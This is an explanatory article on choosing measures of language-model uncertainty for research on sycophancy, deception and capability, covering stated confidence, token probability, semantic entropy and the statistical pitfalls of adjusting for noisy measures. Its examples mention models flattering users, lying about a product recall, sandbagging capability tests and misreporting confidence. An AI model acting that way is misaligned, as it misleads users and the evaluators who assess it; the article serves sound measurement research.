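# Choosing a measure of model uncertainty for studies of sycophancy, deception and capability

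## Why studies of model behaviour measure uncertainty, and four ways to do it

Some researchers study whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, flatter users, lie, or deliberately perform below their ability. Researchers often need to estimate how sure the model was of its answer in these studies, because the same behaviour can have different causes. Four estimates are in common use: the confidence the model states when asked, the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, the agreement among repeated answers, and the entropy (a measure of spread) over the meanings of those answers. These can give very different numbers for the same question, so a study's conclusion may depend on which one it uses.

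Suppose a user asks a model where a little-known painter was born. The model names city A, the user replies, "I don't think that's right", and the model switches to city B. If the model would have named A every time anyone asked, the objection changed a stable answer, and a researcher has good reason to call the switch sycophancy, the tendency of a model to side with the user at the cost of accuracy. If the model was guessing among three cities, the switch is much weaker evidence of sycophancy, because the model had little reason to stick with A and the user's doubt is weak evidence that A was wrong. The transcript is the same in both cases, so a study that measures the flip rate, the share of cases in which a model abandons its first answer after a user's follow-up, can't distinguish sycophancy from guessing unless it also measures how sure the model was beforehand.

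Studies of deception face a similar ambiguity. If a model tells a customer that a product has never had a safety recall when it has had one, the statement is a lie only if the model believed the recall was real. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, from errors a model repeats consistently because it learned them from bad data, and from lies in pursuit of a reward. In a capability test, a model that fails a chemistry question may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and answer badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evidence that the model was sure of the right answer would point to sandbagging, though a model that misreports its answer can also misreport its confidence.

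A covariate is a quantity that researchers measure alongside a behaviour to help interpret it, and uncertainty can serve as one in four ways. As a statistical control, it is included in a regression with the factor of interest, for example to test whether rude objections cause more flips than polite ones among answers of equal confidence. As a moderator, it divides the data. Objections might overturn half of the low-confidence answers and almost none of the rest, and that difference would be the finding. As a matching variable, it lets a researcher who is comparing history questions with medical ones pair each history question with a medical question on which the model was equally sure. As a filter, it determines which cases to remove. A study of lying might keep only the questions that the model answered identically ten times out of ten, and treat the model as knowing those answers.

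### The four estimators

All four estimators build on the way a language model generates text. The model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how it draws. At temperature 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely token. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sorts estimators by the access they require. Black-box methods need only the text a model returns, while white-box methods need its token probabilities or internal states.

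Stated confidence is the simplest measure to obtain. The researcher adds a question such as "How confident are you, from 0 to 100?", finds the number in the reply, and divides it by 100. Some studies use a scale of words instead. The method needs only the model's text output and takes one call to the model, or two if the question comes after the answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, points out that it is the only measure available for many widely deployed models. However, the number is itself generated text, which a model may produce by habit. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, of three to nine billion parameters, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage, whether or not the answer is right.

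Token probability bypasses the self-report. If the answer *s* has *N* tokens, its probability given the prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Since nearly every factor is below 1, long answers score low merely for being long. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the factors in place of their product:

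$$\bar{P}(s \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\right)$$

This length-normalized form assumes that long answers are, on average, no less certain than short ones. Farquhar and colleagues say it has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. On multiple-choice questions, the answer is usually a single letter, so there is no need to correct for length. One call is enough, but the provider has to expose the probabilities. When a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, the reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model reaches the answer token. The probability there is therefore close to 1 and, as Kumaran notes, reflects very little of the model's uncertainty.

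A variant called P(True) applies token probability to a verdict on a finished answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model propose an answer *a*, showed it the question and the answer together, and asked whether the answer was true or false. The score is the probability of the token "True":

$$P(\text{True}) = P(\text{“True”} \mid x, a, \text{request for a verdict})$$

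Measuring P(True) takes a second call to the model and, again, access to token probabilities. A researcher without that access can ask for the verdict many times and count how often the model judges the answer true. The scores improved when the prompt also listed other answers the model had given to the same question. Kadavath and colleagues note that the model in their set-up could not tell its own tokens from tokens supplied by someone else. P(True) therefore rates an answer regardless of who gave it, which matters to anyone who reads it as the model's view of its own answer.

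Sampling agreement comes from repetition. The researcher asks the same question *M* times, each time in a fresh conversation and at a temperature that lets the answers vary, and divides the count of the commonest answer by *M*:

$$A = \frac{\max_c n_c}{M}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of times answer *c* came up. The method needs only the text of the answers, but it takes *M* calls per question. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 answers at temperature 1 and shows that the method breaks down when a question has several correct answers. When the model is asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol and 18 of 20 answers are right, all 18 name acetaminophen, so agreement is 0.9. If it is asked for any over-the-counter headache drug, 18 right answers may be split between acetaminophen and ibuprofen, which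 lowers the confidence estimate to 0.3 in the paper's illustration, although the model is right just as often. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) varies the question instead of the random draw. It puts the question in seven forms with the same meaning and takes the share of the 21 possible pairs of answers that match.

Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers, not only the most common one. It also treats free-text answers that differ in wording but not in meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) defined the measure in *Semantic Uncertainty*. The researcher samples *M* answers, groups them by meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups.

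The sorting rests on mutual entailment. Two answers belong together if each logically implies the other, given the question. "He was born in Lyon" implies "He was born in France", but the implication does not run backwards, so those two stay apart. The word "Paris" alone implies nothing, yet as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it is equivalent to the full sentence. A second language model, often a much smaller one, makes these judgements in both directions. Because sameness of meaning carries over from one member of a group to the next, a new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing group. Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier against 300 hand-labelled cases and found it right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. The entropy is then

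$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of group *c*. In the original version a researcher adds up the sequence probabilities of the answers in each group, which requires white-box access. Farquhar and colleagues added a version that needs only text and sets $p(c) = n_c/M$; they report that it performs about as well. They used ten samples per question. The result is 0 when every answer means the same and $\log_2 M$ when no two do. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, divide by that maximum to get a figure between 0 and 1.

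Grouping answers still requires judgement. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the launch date of a television service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The classifier put these in separate groups, so the method flagged the model as uncertain when it was arguably just varying its precision.

### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a researcher asks about the painter's birthplace ten times. Four replies read "City A" and two read "The painter was born in city A". Three name city B, all in one wording, and one names city C. Over the four wordings the entropy is

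$$-(0.4\log_2 0.4 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.85 \text{ bits}$$

and over the three meanings it is

$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}.$$

The 0.55-bit difference between them comes entirely from the two ways of naming city A. Sampling agreement is 0.6 if the researcher counts answers by meaning and 0.4 if a program compares them as strings.

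To illustrate token probability, suppose "City A" consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Their product is about 0.41, in line with four appearances in ten, and their geometric mean is 0.74. Suppose the longer sentence has eight tokens and a total probability of 0.2. Its geometric mean is 0.82, so it gets a higher length-normalized score than "City A" even though it is less likely. None of these figures is the probability that the model names city A, which is about 0.6, the sum of the probabilities of the two wordings. Finally, suppose the model states 95% when asked for its confidence, and P(True) is 0.70.

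| Estimator | Reading for city A | Access | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 95% | Text | 1 or 2 |
| Token probability, "City A" | 0.41 (length-normalized: 0.74) | Token probabilities | 1 |
| P(True) | 0.70 | Token probabilities | 2, plus any extra samples shown |
| Sampling agreement | 0.60 | Text | 10 |
| Semantic entropy | 1.30 bits, on a scale from 0 to 3.32 | Text, or token probabilities for the weighted version | 10, plus the entailment checks |

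Now the user objects and the model switches to city B. A researcher who relied on stated confidence would record that the model abandoned a near-certain answer, while one who relied on sampling agreement would point out that the model names some other city in four out of ten fresh samples even without an objection. Gaps at least this wide occur in practice. Wang and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 94.8% and an average agreement of 51.3% for one model on the same questions.

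### Correctness, belief and commitment

The estimators diverge partly because a confidence figure can describe the chance that the answer is right, what the model takes to be true (its belief), or how firmly the model will stand by the answer (its commitment). These three can easily differ. Suppose the training text often repeats the false claim that a painter was born in city A, and the model names A ten times out of ten. The answer has no chance of being right and the belief is strong on any ordinary understanding of the word, but we don't yet know whether the model will keep to A when a user objects.

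Researchers have mostly tested confidence measures against correctness, by checking calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. It is commonly summarised by the expected calibration error. To calculate this, Kadavath and colleagues sorted predictions into ten bins of equal size and averaged the distance between predicted probability and observed frequency. Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (ties count as half). An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that states 95% confidence in every answer and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its right and wrong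 answers have the same score.

The field's founding papers used these criteria, on models that are now several generations old. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt showed the lettered options. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that, for chatbots trained on human feedback, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with half the calibration error. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) tested several ways of eliciting a stated figure and found that miscalibration persisted across them. Kuhn and colleagues justified semantic entropy by how well it predicted accuracy. So did Farquhar and colleagues, who reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for it over 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.698 for P(True)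 and 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning.

Studies of sycophancy or lying usually need a measure of what the model believes. Predicting correctness well does not make a measure suitable for them, and can make it less suitable. An ideal predictor of correctness would give the false claim about the painter a low score because the claim is false. A sycophancy study that used this score would then classify the model as guessing when it had in fact abandoned a settled answer. Bao and colleagues observe that the common signals capture different aspects of a model's behaviour and need not measure any single internal belief.

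Psychologists call the general issue construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. They developed the idea for tests of things nobody can check directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered any evidence of construct validity.

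Measuring a model's beliefs is difficult partly because the concept of belief may not apply to models. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have credences, or degrees of confidence in propositions. They also raise doubts about whether stated confidence, repeated answers or token probabilities would reveal credences if models had them.

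Their argument about repeated answers turns on temperature. The model assigns each possible token *k* a raw score $x_k$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the temperature *T* as a divisor:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}$$

Suppose each city were a single token, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Expected agreement rises from 0.60 to 0.78, although nothing inside the model has changed. Keeling and Street accept that temperature 1 with no unlikely tokens cut off is a natural setting, because it reproduces the distribution the model learned in training. (The standard recipe for semantic entropy differs slightly, because Farquhar and colleagues did cut off unlikely tokens.) But Keeling and Street see no positive reason why the spread of answers at that setting should equal a degree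 of belief.

Token probabilities have a different defect, which is that they attach to tokens rather than to the propositions a model might believe. Asked whether a certain person directed a certain film, a model can assent with "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so the probability of "Yes" alone is too low to represent its belief. Adding up the probabilities of all the words of assent still leaves some probability on words that don't answer the question. Dividing by the total for assent and denial removes those words, but it also discards "probably" and "perhaps", which express an attitude to the proposition. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities. Grouping answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy, handles synonyms among the answers but not changes in the question's wording.

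A behavioural study can use a weaker notion of belief than credence. For example, it might define a belief as an answer that stays the same across rewordings of the question and across settings where the model has no incentive to distort it. Researchers can test an estimator against this definition, and readers can reject the definition if they find it too weak. If a study just reports a confidence score and calls it belief, readers have no definition to assess.

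Kumaran tested commitment more directly. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Then, in a step it had not been told to expect, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain with "I don't know". Across four models that do not reason at length and two sets of questions, confidence stated on a scale of words predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For token probability, the median difference was 0.02.

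Such a gap could arise even if confidence contained only evidence about the truth, because if a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some threshold, confidence will predict the choice almost perfectly. Kumaran addressed this by removing from stated confidence the part that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). Recordings of one model's internal activity, taken just after the answer and before any mention of abstaining, also predicted the later choice better than correctness (AUROC 0.94 versus 0.66).

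The control works only to the extent that token probability captures the evidence behind an answer. That assumption is reasonable for the four models in question but doubtful for models that reason before answering, in which stated confidence showed a similar gap. Kumaran also offered a mild choice, between showing an answer and withholding it. The experiment did not test whether a model keeps its answer after a user has called it wrong, which is a harder test of commitment.

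## How errors in a confidence measure change the result of a study

Every confidence measure contains error. If a model would name city A in 70% of a very large number of samples, a batch of ten may easily include five or nine that name it, and a model may state 95% confidence only because it often gives that figure. When a study adjusts for uncertainty as a covariate but measures it badly, part of the effect of uncertainty stays in the comparison and looks like an effect of something else. More data makes the biased result look more certain without removing the bias.

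### The adjusted difference

Suppose a study compares two models, A and B, and asks whether B gives in to users more readily or is just less sure of its answers. Uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, and B's is higher than A's by *D* on average. In both models the chance of a flip rises with true uncertainty at slope *b*, so a slope of 0.4 means that an answer with uncertainty 0.5 flips 20 percentage points more often than one with none. Let *t* be the true difference, meaning the extra flipping B would show if both models were equally sure. The raw gap in flip rates then has two parts:

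$$\text{raw gap} = t + bD$$

*The Ancova model for comparing two groups* (Schwarz, 2025) sets out the standard adjustment, which subtracts the part of the difference in outcome between the groups that the covariate predicts. That part is the gap between the groups on the covariate multiplied by the slope of the outcome on the covariate within each group. With a perfect measure, the gap is *D* and the slope is *b*, so subtracting *bD* leaves *t*.

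Now let the measure be true uncertainty plus random error. The error averages zero in both models, so the measured gap is still *D*. The slope shrinks, however. A regression slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the predictor. Random error has nothing to do with flipping, so it leaves the covariance alone, but it adds to the variance. The reliability *r* is the share of the measure's variance that comes from true uncertainty, so the slope falls from *b* to *br*, and the adjustment subtracts too little:

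$$\text{adjusted gap} = (t + bD) - brD = t + b(1-r)D$$

If *b* = 0.4, *D* = 0.3 and there is no true difference in sycophancy between A and B, the raw gap is 12 percentage points, all of it due to uncertainty. At a reliability of 0.5, the adjustment removes half of this gap, so B still looks 6 points more sycophantic than A. At a reliability of 0.9, the remaining false gap is 1.2 points.

Matching questions on measured uncertainty has the same problem. Suppose A's mean uncertainty is 0.2 and B's is 0.5, and a researcher pairs a question from each with a measured uncertainty of 0.35. This is high for A, and high readings tend to include some upward error, so the true value is probably closer to A's mean. If the measure's reliability is 0.5, the best estimate is halfway between the reading and the mean, at 0.275. The same reading is low for B, so the best estimate there is 0.425. The two questions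 appear matched, but their estimated true values differ by 0.15, which at a slope of 0.4 produces the same 6 points.

In *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact*, Eriksson and Häggström (2014) derived a bias of the same form for studies of learning that adjust for a test taken before training. They simulated 105 children whose ability never changed, with half of the variance in test scores due to chance. A trait correlated only with the children's ability appeared to predict improvement in more than 98% of 1,000 simulated datasets.

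The reliability of sampling agreement depends partly on the number of samples. If the true shares have a variance of 0.04 across questions, ten samples add an error variance of about 0.02, which gives a reliability of about 0.67 and a false gap of 4 points. Forty samples would raise reliability to 0.89 and cut the false gap to 1.3 points. The relevant reliability is the one within each model, because pooling the two models counts the difference between their means as true variation and makes the measure look better than it is. In the example with a reliability of 0.5, pooling equal numbers of questions would raise the estimate to 0.61, but the false gap would still be 6 points.

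### Errors that differ between models

So far the error has been pure chance, equally likely to raise or lower a reading for either model. Models also differ in how they express doubt. Let *δ* be the amount by which the measure overstates B's uncertainty relative to A's. The measured gap becomes *D* + *δ*, and the adjusted gap is

$$t + b(1-r)D - br\delta$$

If the measure understates B's uncertainty by 0.2, *δ* is −0.2 and the measured gap in uncertainty is only 0.1. The table shows the false gap in sycophancy, in percentage points, when the models are equally sycophantic. At a reliability of 0.5, this false gap grows from 6 points to 10, close to the 12 points the study would have found without adjusting.

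| Reliability | Random error only | B under-reports its doubt by 0.2 | B over-reports its doubt by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.4 | −6.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 8.0 | −8.0 |

Drawing more samples or averaging more readings does not remove this kind of error. A perfectly repeatable measure still leaves an error of 8 points in one direction or the other. When B over-reports, a reliable measure distorts the result more than a noisy one, because it gets more weight in the analysis.

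The same error can hide or reverse a real effect. Suppose B flips 6 points more often than A at equal uncertainty but over-reports its doubt by 0.2, and the reliability is 0.9. The adjusted gap is then zero. If the true difference is 3 points, the adjusted gap is −3, and A wrongly appears more sycophantic. Stated confidence differed enough from sampling agreement in Wang and colleagues' tests that a shift of 0.2 is not extreme.

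Random error can also reverse a result, but only when the true difference is in the opposite direction to the difference in uncertainty. If B were actually 3 points less sycophantic, a reliability of 0.5 would make it look 3 points more sycophantic. Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, point to a real example from the evaluation of Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor children. Controlling for an imperfect measure made the programme look harmful.

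Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024), in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, list as a common mistake the belief that measurement error can only weaken a result. When the errors are correlated with other variables in the analysis, they argue, nobody can predict the bias without knowing how the errors arise. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, argue that when researchers use language models to label texts, labels that are 95% accurate can still bias a later regression by any amount if the mistakes depend on the variables under study.

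### False positives in large studies

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, worked out how often random error alone produces a spurious finding. In their opening example, ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths both rise on hot days and have no other connection. Controlling for recorded temperature removes the correlation between them. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, a statistically significant correlation remained in 92% of 10,000 simulated summers of 120 days each.

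They then calculated the false positive rate for a range of studies, using a test that should give 5%. With a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, the rate was 9% for a study of 300 cases with correlations of 0.4. It was 25% for a study of 30,000 cases, even though the correlations were only 0.2. With a reliability of 0.4, the rates rose to 19% and 76%.

The false-positive rate rises with sample size because the bias stays the same while the margin of error shrinks. This matters for studies of language models, where an extra thousand questions cost little. If about 30% of answers flip, the standard error of the adjusted difference between two models is roughly 7 points with 100 questions per model and 2 points with 1,000. A false gap of 6 points would fall within the margin of error in the small study but look like a clear finding in the large one.

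Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives are most common when reliability is moderate, between about 0.3 and 0.7, and rare when it is close to zero, but this result doesn't apply to comparisons of two models. They become rare in that study because very unreliable measures make every association too weak to detect, including that of the predictor being tested. A researcher who compares two models knows without error which model gave each answer, so the false gap *b*(1 − *r*)*D* keeps growing as reliability falls, until it equals the whole effect of uncertainty at zero reliability.

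The same calculations undermine a common argument for treating two measures as distinct. Two noisy measures of the same thing can each predict an outcome when a regression includes both, so finding that stated confidence and token probability each predict flipping doesn't show that they capture different things. With reliabilities of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, Westfall and Yarkoni put the error rate for inferring that two measures are distinct above 65% at 300 cases. This objection applies less to Kumaran's evidence that stated confidence tracks commitment than to most such evidence, because any evidence about the truth that the controls missed should have predicted correctness as well as the model's choice, and it didn't.

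### When adjusting still helps

Adjusting for confidence can still bring the result closer to the truth, even when the measure contains errors. In the first example, the raw gap was 12 points, the adjusted gap was 6 and the true gap was zero. If the error is random and the models don't differ in any other way, the adjusted gap always lies between the raw gap and the true gap. Steiner and Kim (2016), in *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, likewise conclude that adjusting for a single badly measured variable always reduces the bias if that variable is the only source of confounding.

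*A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (Zhang and Lee, 2024) extends this beyond straight-line relationships. In the example, among answers with the same true uncertainty, the measure's error must be unrelated to which model is answering and to whether it flips. As true uncertainty rises, the flip rate and the mix of models must each shift in only one direction, and the measure must tend to rise. The result also covers measures that sort answers into a few bins.

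The guarantee fails when something else also differs between the models. Suppose the study accidentally put milder objections to B, which lowered its flip rate by 10 points regardless of uncertainty, and nobody recorded this. The raw gap is now 12 − 10 = 2 points, which is nearly right by luck. Adjusting with a reliability of 0.5 gives −4, and adjusting with a perfect measure gives −10. Steiner and Kim show that an unreliable measure can leave less bias than a reliable one, because the reliable measure removes more of an error that was cancelling another. Adding a second covariate is not a safe remedy either. Sengewald and Pohl (2019), in *Compensation and Amplification of Attenuation Bias in Causal Effect Estimates*, found that this can greatly increase the bias, even when the original noisy covariate is fairly reliable.

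A study that puts the same questions and objections to both models avoids many of these hidden differences, but it still requires that the measure's error not depend on the model. Sampling agreement at a fixed temperature arguably meets this condition. Stated confidence is unlikely to, since models clearly differ in how they report it.

### Ceilings and cut-offs

A confidence measure is of little use for adjusting results if nearly every answer gets the same score, as happens with small models that habitually state near-maximum confidence. Sampling agreement also has a ceiling. If a model would give an answer 95% of the time, about 60% of batches of ten samples will contain only that answer, and the researcher then can't distinguish the model from one that always gives it. In *Type I Error Inflation in the Presence of a Ceiling Effect*, Austin and Brunner (2003) simulated studies that controlled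 for a variable with a ceiling. Tests that should have given 5% false positives gave rates approaching 100% in large samples. They considered statistical fixes but mainly advised building a scale without a ceiling.

Researchers often create a similar problem themselves by splitting a continuous measure into "certain" and "uncertain". In the running example, suppose the measure is perfect, true uncertainty follows a bell curve within each model with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the cutoff is midway between the two means. Adjusting for the two categories still leaves a false gap of about 4.5 points, because the "uncertain" answers are on average more uncertain in B than in A, and the adjustment doesn't account for differences within a category.

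*Effects of categorization method, regression type, and variable distribution* (Barnwell-Ménard, Li and Cohen, 2015) reports 9,600 simulations of such cuts. The false-positive rate exceeded 10% in most scenarios and often reached 100%, and it was higher with fewer categories and larger samples. The exception was when the continuous measure stood in for something with only two states. A researcher who defends a cut on those grounds would need evidence that a model either knows a fact or doesn't. The model in the painter example wavers among three cities, which doesn't seem to fit either state.

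### Adjusting for something the treatment has changed

Even an accurate confidence measure distorts a study's result if the researcher takes it too late. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether rude objections make a model change its answers more often than polite ones. The model starts with 200 firm answers and 200 shaky ones, and the researcher tests all 400 with each kind of objection. Polite objections overturn 40% of the shaky answers and 10% of the firm ones, while rude objections overturn 45% and 15%. The researcher asks for the model's confidence after the objection and analyses only the low-confidence answers.

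After a polite objection, the 200 shaky answers have low confidence and 80 of them flip, which is 40%. A rude objection also lowers the model's confidence in 100 of the firm answers, so the low-confidence group now contains 300. Of these, 90 shaky answers and 15 firm ones flip, which is 35%. Rudeness therefore appears to reduce flipping by 5 points, when it actually increases flipping among the shaky answers by 5 points, from 40% to 45%. The error arises because the filter selects only shaky answers after polite objections but a mixture of shaky and firm ones after rude objections.

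*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows how controlling for something the treatment affects can bias a result, using the example of a class meant to raise voter turnout. If researchers control for political interest measured after the class, they compare people who remained uninterested despite the class with uninterested people who never took it. The first group contains a larger share of people who are unlikely to vote under any circumstances, so a useful class can look harmful. The bias can be of any size and in either direction, and it arises whether researchers include the variable in a regression, use it to divide the data or use it to drop cases. Researchers had done one of these things in 35 of 75 experiments published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014.

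Measuring confidence before the treatment prevents the treatment from affecting the measurement, but the question can itself change the behaviour. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off for surveys, where asking people about a topic first may alter how they react to what follows. Similarly, a language model that has just written "95%" has that figure in its context when the user objects. Unlike survey researchers, those who study models can avoid this problem by asking for the confidence in a separate copy of the conversation under test.

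## Comparing confidence measures on the same questions and answers

Researchers can't observe a model's true uncertainty, so they can't directly determine the error in a confidence measure. They can apply several measures to the same questions and check whether the results agree, as two studies from October 2026 do. One compares three kinds of measure question by question, and the other keeps a model's answer fixed and changes only the confidence measure.

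### Three measures in five small models

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Four are instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests), and one is a base model without that training. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets, for a total of 30 combinations of model and question set and 15,000 answers. Three sets were factual (popular subjects, obscure subjects, and a set written to be difficult) and three were mathematical (school word problems, easier competition problems and harder ones). The team pre-registered its hypotheses, committing to them and to the criteria for passing before it saw the results.

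The models stated their confidence in three formats. In the number format, they gave a whole number from 0 to 100. In the label format, they picked one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". In the choice format, they could answer or pass. They gained one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one and scored zero for a pass.

Ghosh and colleagues also measured agreement among ten answers sampled at temperature 0.8, and they trained probes. A probe is a simple classifier whose input is a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes. These probes used the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the ten sampled answers would vary in meaning more than was typical for that model and question set.

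If the three formats reflect the same underlying confidence, they should rank the questions in roughly the same order. The team required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The measured correlations were +0.126 between number and label, −0.069 between number and choice, and +0.247 between label and choice.

These correlations are low partly because the stated confidence numbers hardly vary, with 13,121 of the 15,000 at 90 or above. The choice format also limits the correlation because it has only two outcomes, although with one pass for every three answers, the correlation with a scale that has no ties could still reach 0.75. But the two formats also gave contradictory results. Under the scoring rule, answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, and at 90% the average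 gain is 0.7 points per question. The models nevertheless passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. Such small models may have misapplied the rule, so a pass doesn't prove doubt, but their stated confidence poorly predicted whether they would answer.

Over all the test questions, raw stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.086 with the probe's score, and Ghosh and colleagues report that it was also nearly unrelated to sampling agreement. The correlation with the probe rose to 0.83 after they recalibrated the scores separately for each combination of model and question set. The increase mostly reflects differences in difficulty between the sets. Suppose a model gets 70% of an easy set right and 20% of a hard set, and neither measure can tell right answers from wrong ones within a set. Recalibration then turns both measures into about 0.7 on every easy question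 and 0.2 on every hard one, so they agree almost perfectly but carry no information about individual questions within a set. A behavioural study that pools several tasks before correlating its measures can easily mistake differences in task difficulty for agreement about individual questions.

Sampling agreement and the probe agreed moderately in most combinations. This is weak evidence of a shared underlying confidence, because Ghosh and colleagues had trained the probe to predict disagreement among samples. Much of what the probe picked up may also reflect the question rather than the model. The team trained a second classifier using only weighted counts of the words in the question. In 12 of the 24 usable combinations, and in 9 of the 11 factual ones, it did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe became informative. Deeper layers did beat the word counts, but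 the team had kept only combinations where some layer did.

### Good calibration with little discrimination

The same study shows how a measure can look good on one criterion and poor on another. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence in answer *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed, for weather forecasts, how to split this score into three parts. Group the answers by confidence, and let group *k* contain $n_k$ answers with confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$. If the overall accuracy is *a*, then

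$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \; - \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{difficulty of the set}}$$

The split is exact when all answers in each group have the same confidence, and approximate otherwise. Forecasters call the first part "reliability", which here does not mean freedom from random error. Resolution is how much the groups differ in accuracy, so it is high when the confidence measure separates right answers from wrong ones. The last part is the same for every confidence measure applied to the same answers.

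Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. A measure that gives 0.5 to every answer has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.25. A second measure gives 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 10 are right. It is off by 0.1 in each group, so the calibration term in its Brier score is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Its resolution is 0.09 and its Brier score is 0.17. The second measure is much more useful, but its expected calibration error is worse, at 0.1 compared with 0 for the first.

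Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions in *Calibration Is Not Enough* and included a confidence measure based only on each question's difficulty, regardless of the answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.83. A measure can therefore distinguish correct from incorrect answers well without depending on the particular answer, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model believes that answer.

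Ghosh and colleagues had all three of their measures for 842 test questions, and the models got 28% of the questions right. The top row of the table shows the score for assigning 28% confidence to every answer.

| Measure | Expected calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
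| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had half the calibration error of sampling agreement, but also half the resolution. It lowered the Brier score by 15% compared with the constant guess, while sampling agreement lowered it by 28%.

The raw numbers from the first format could not have been well calibrated, since most were above 90 and most answers were wrong. This comparison uses the five labels, which the team converted to probabilities, then recalibrated. The recalibrated values clustered near the average accuracy, and in 9 of the 10 combinations that supplied these questions, they never exceeded 0.50. Recalibration can correct the overall level of the scores, but it can't add differences between questions that the model never expressed.

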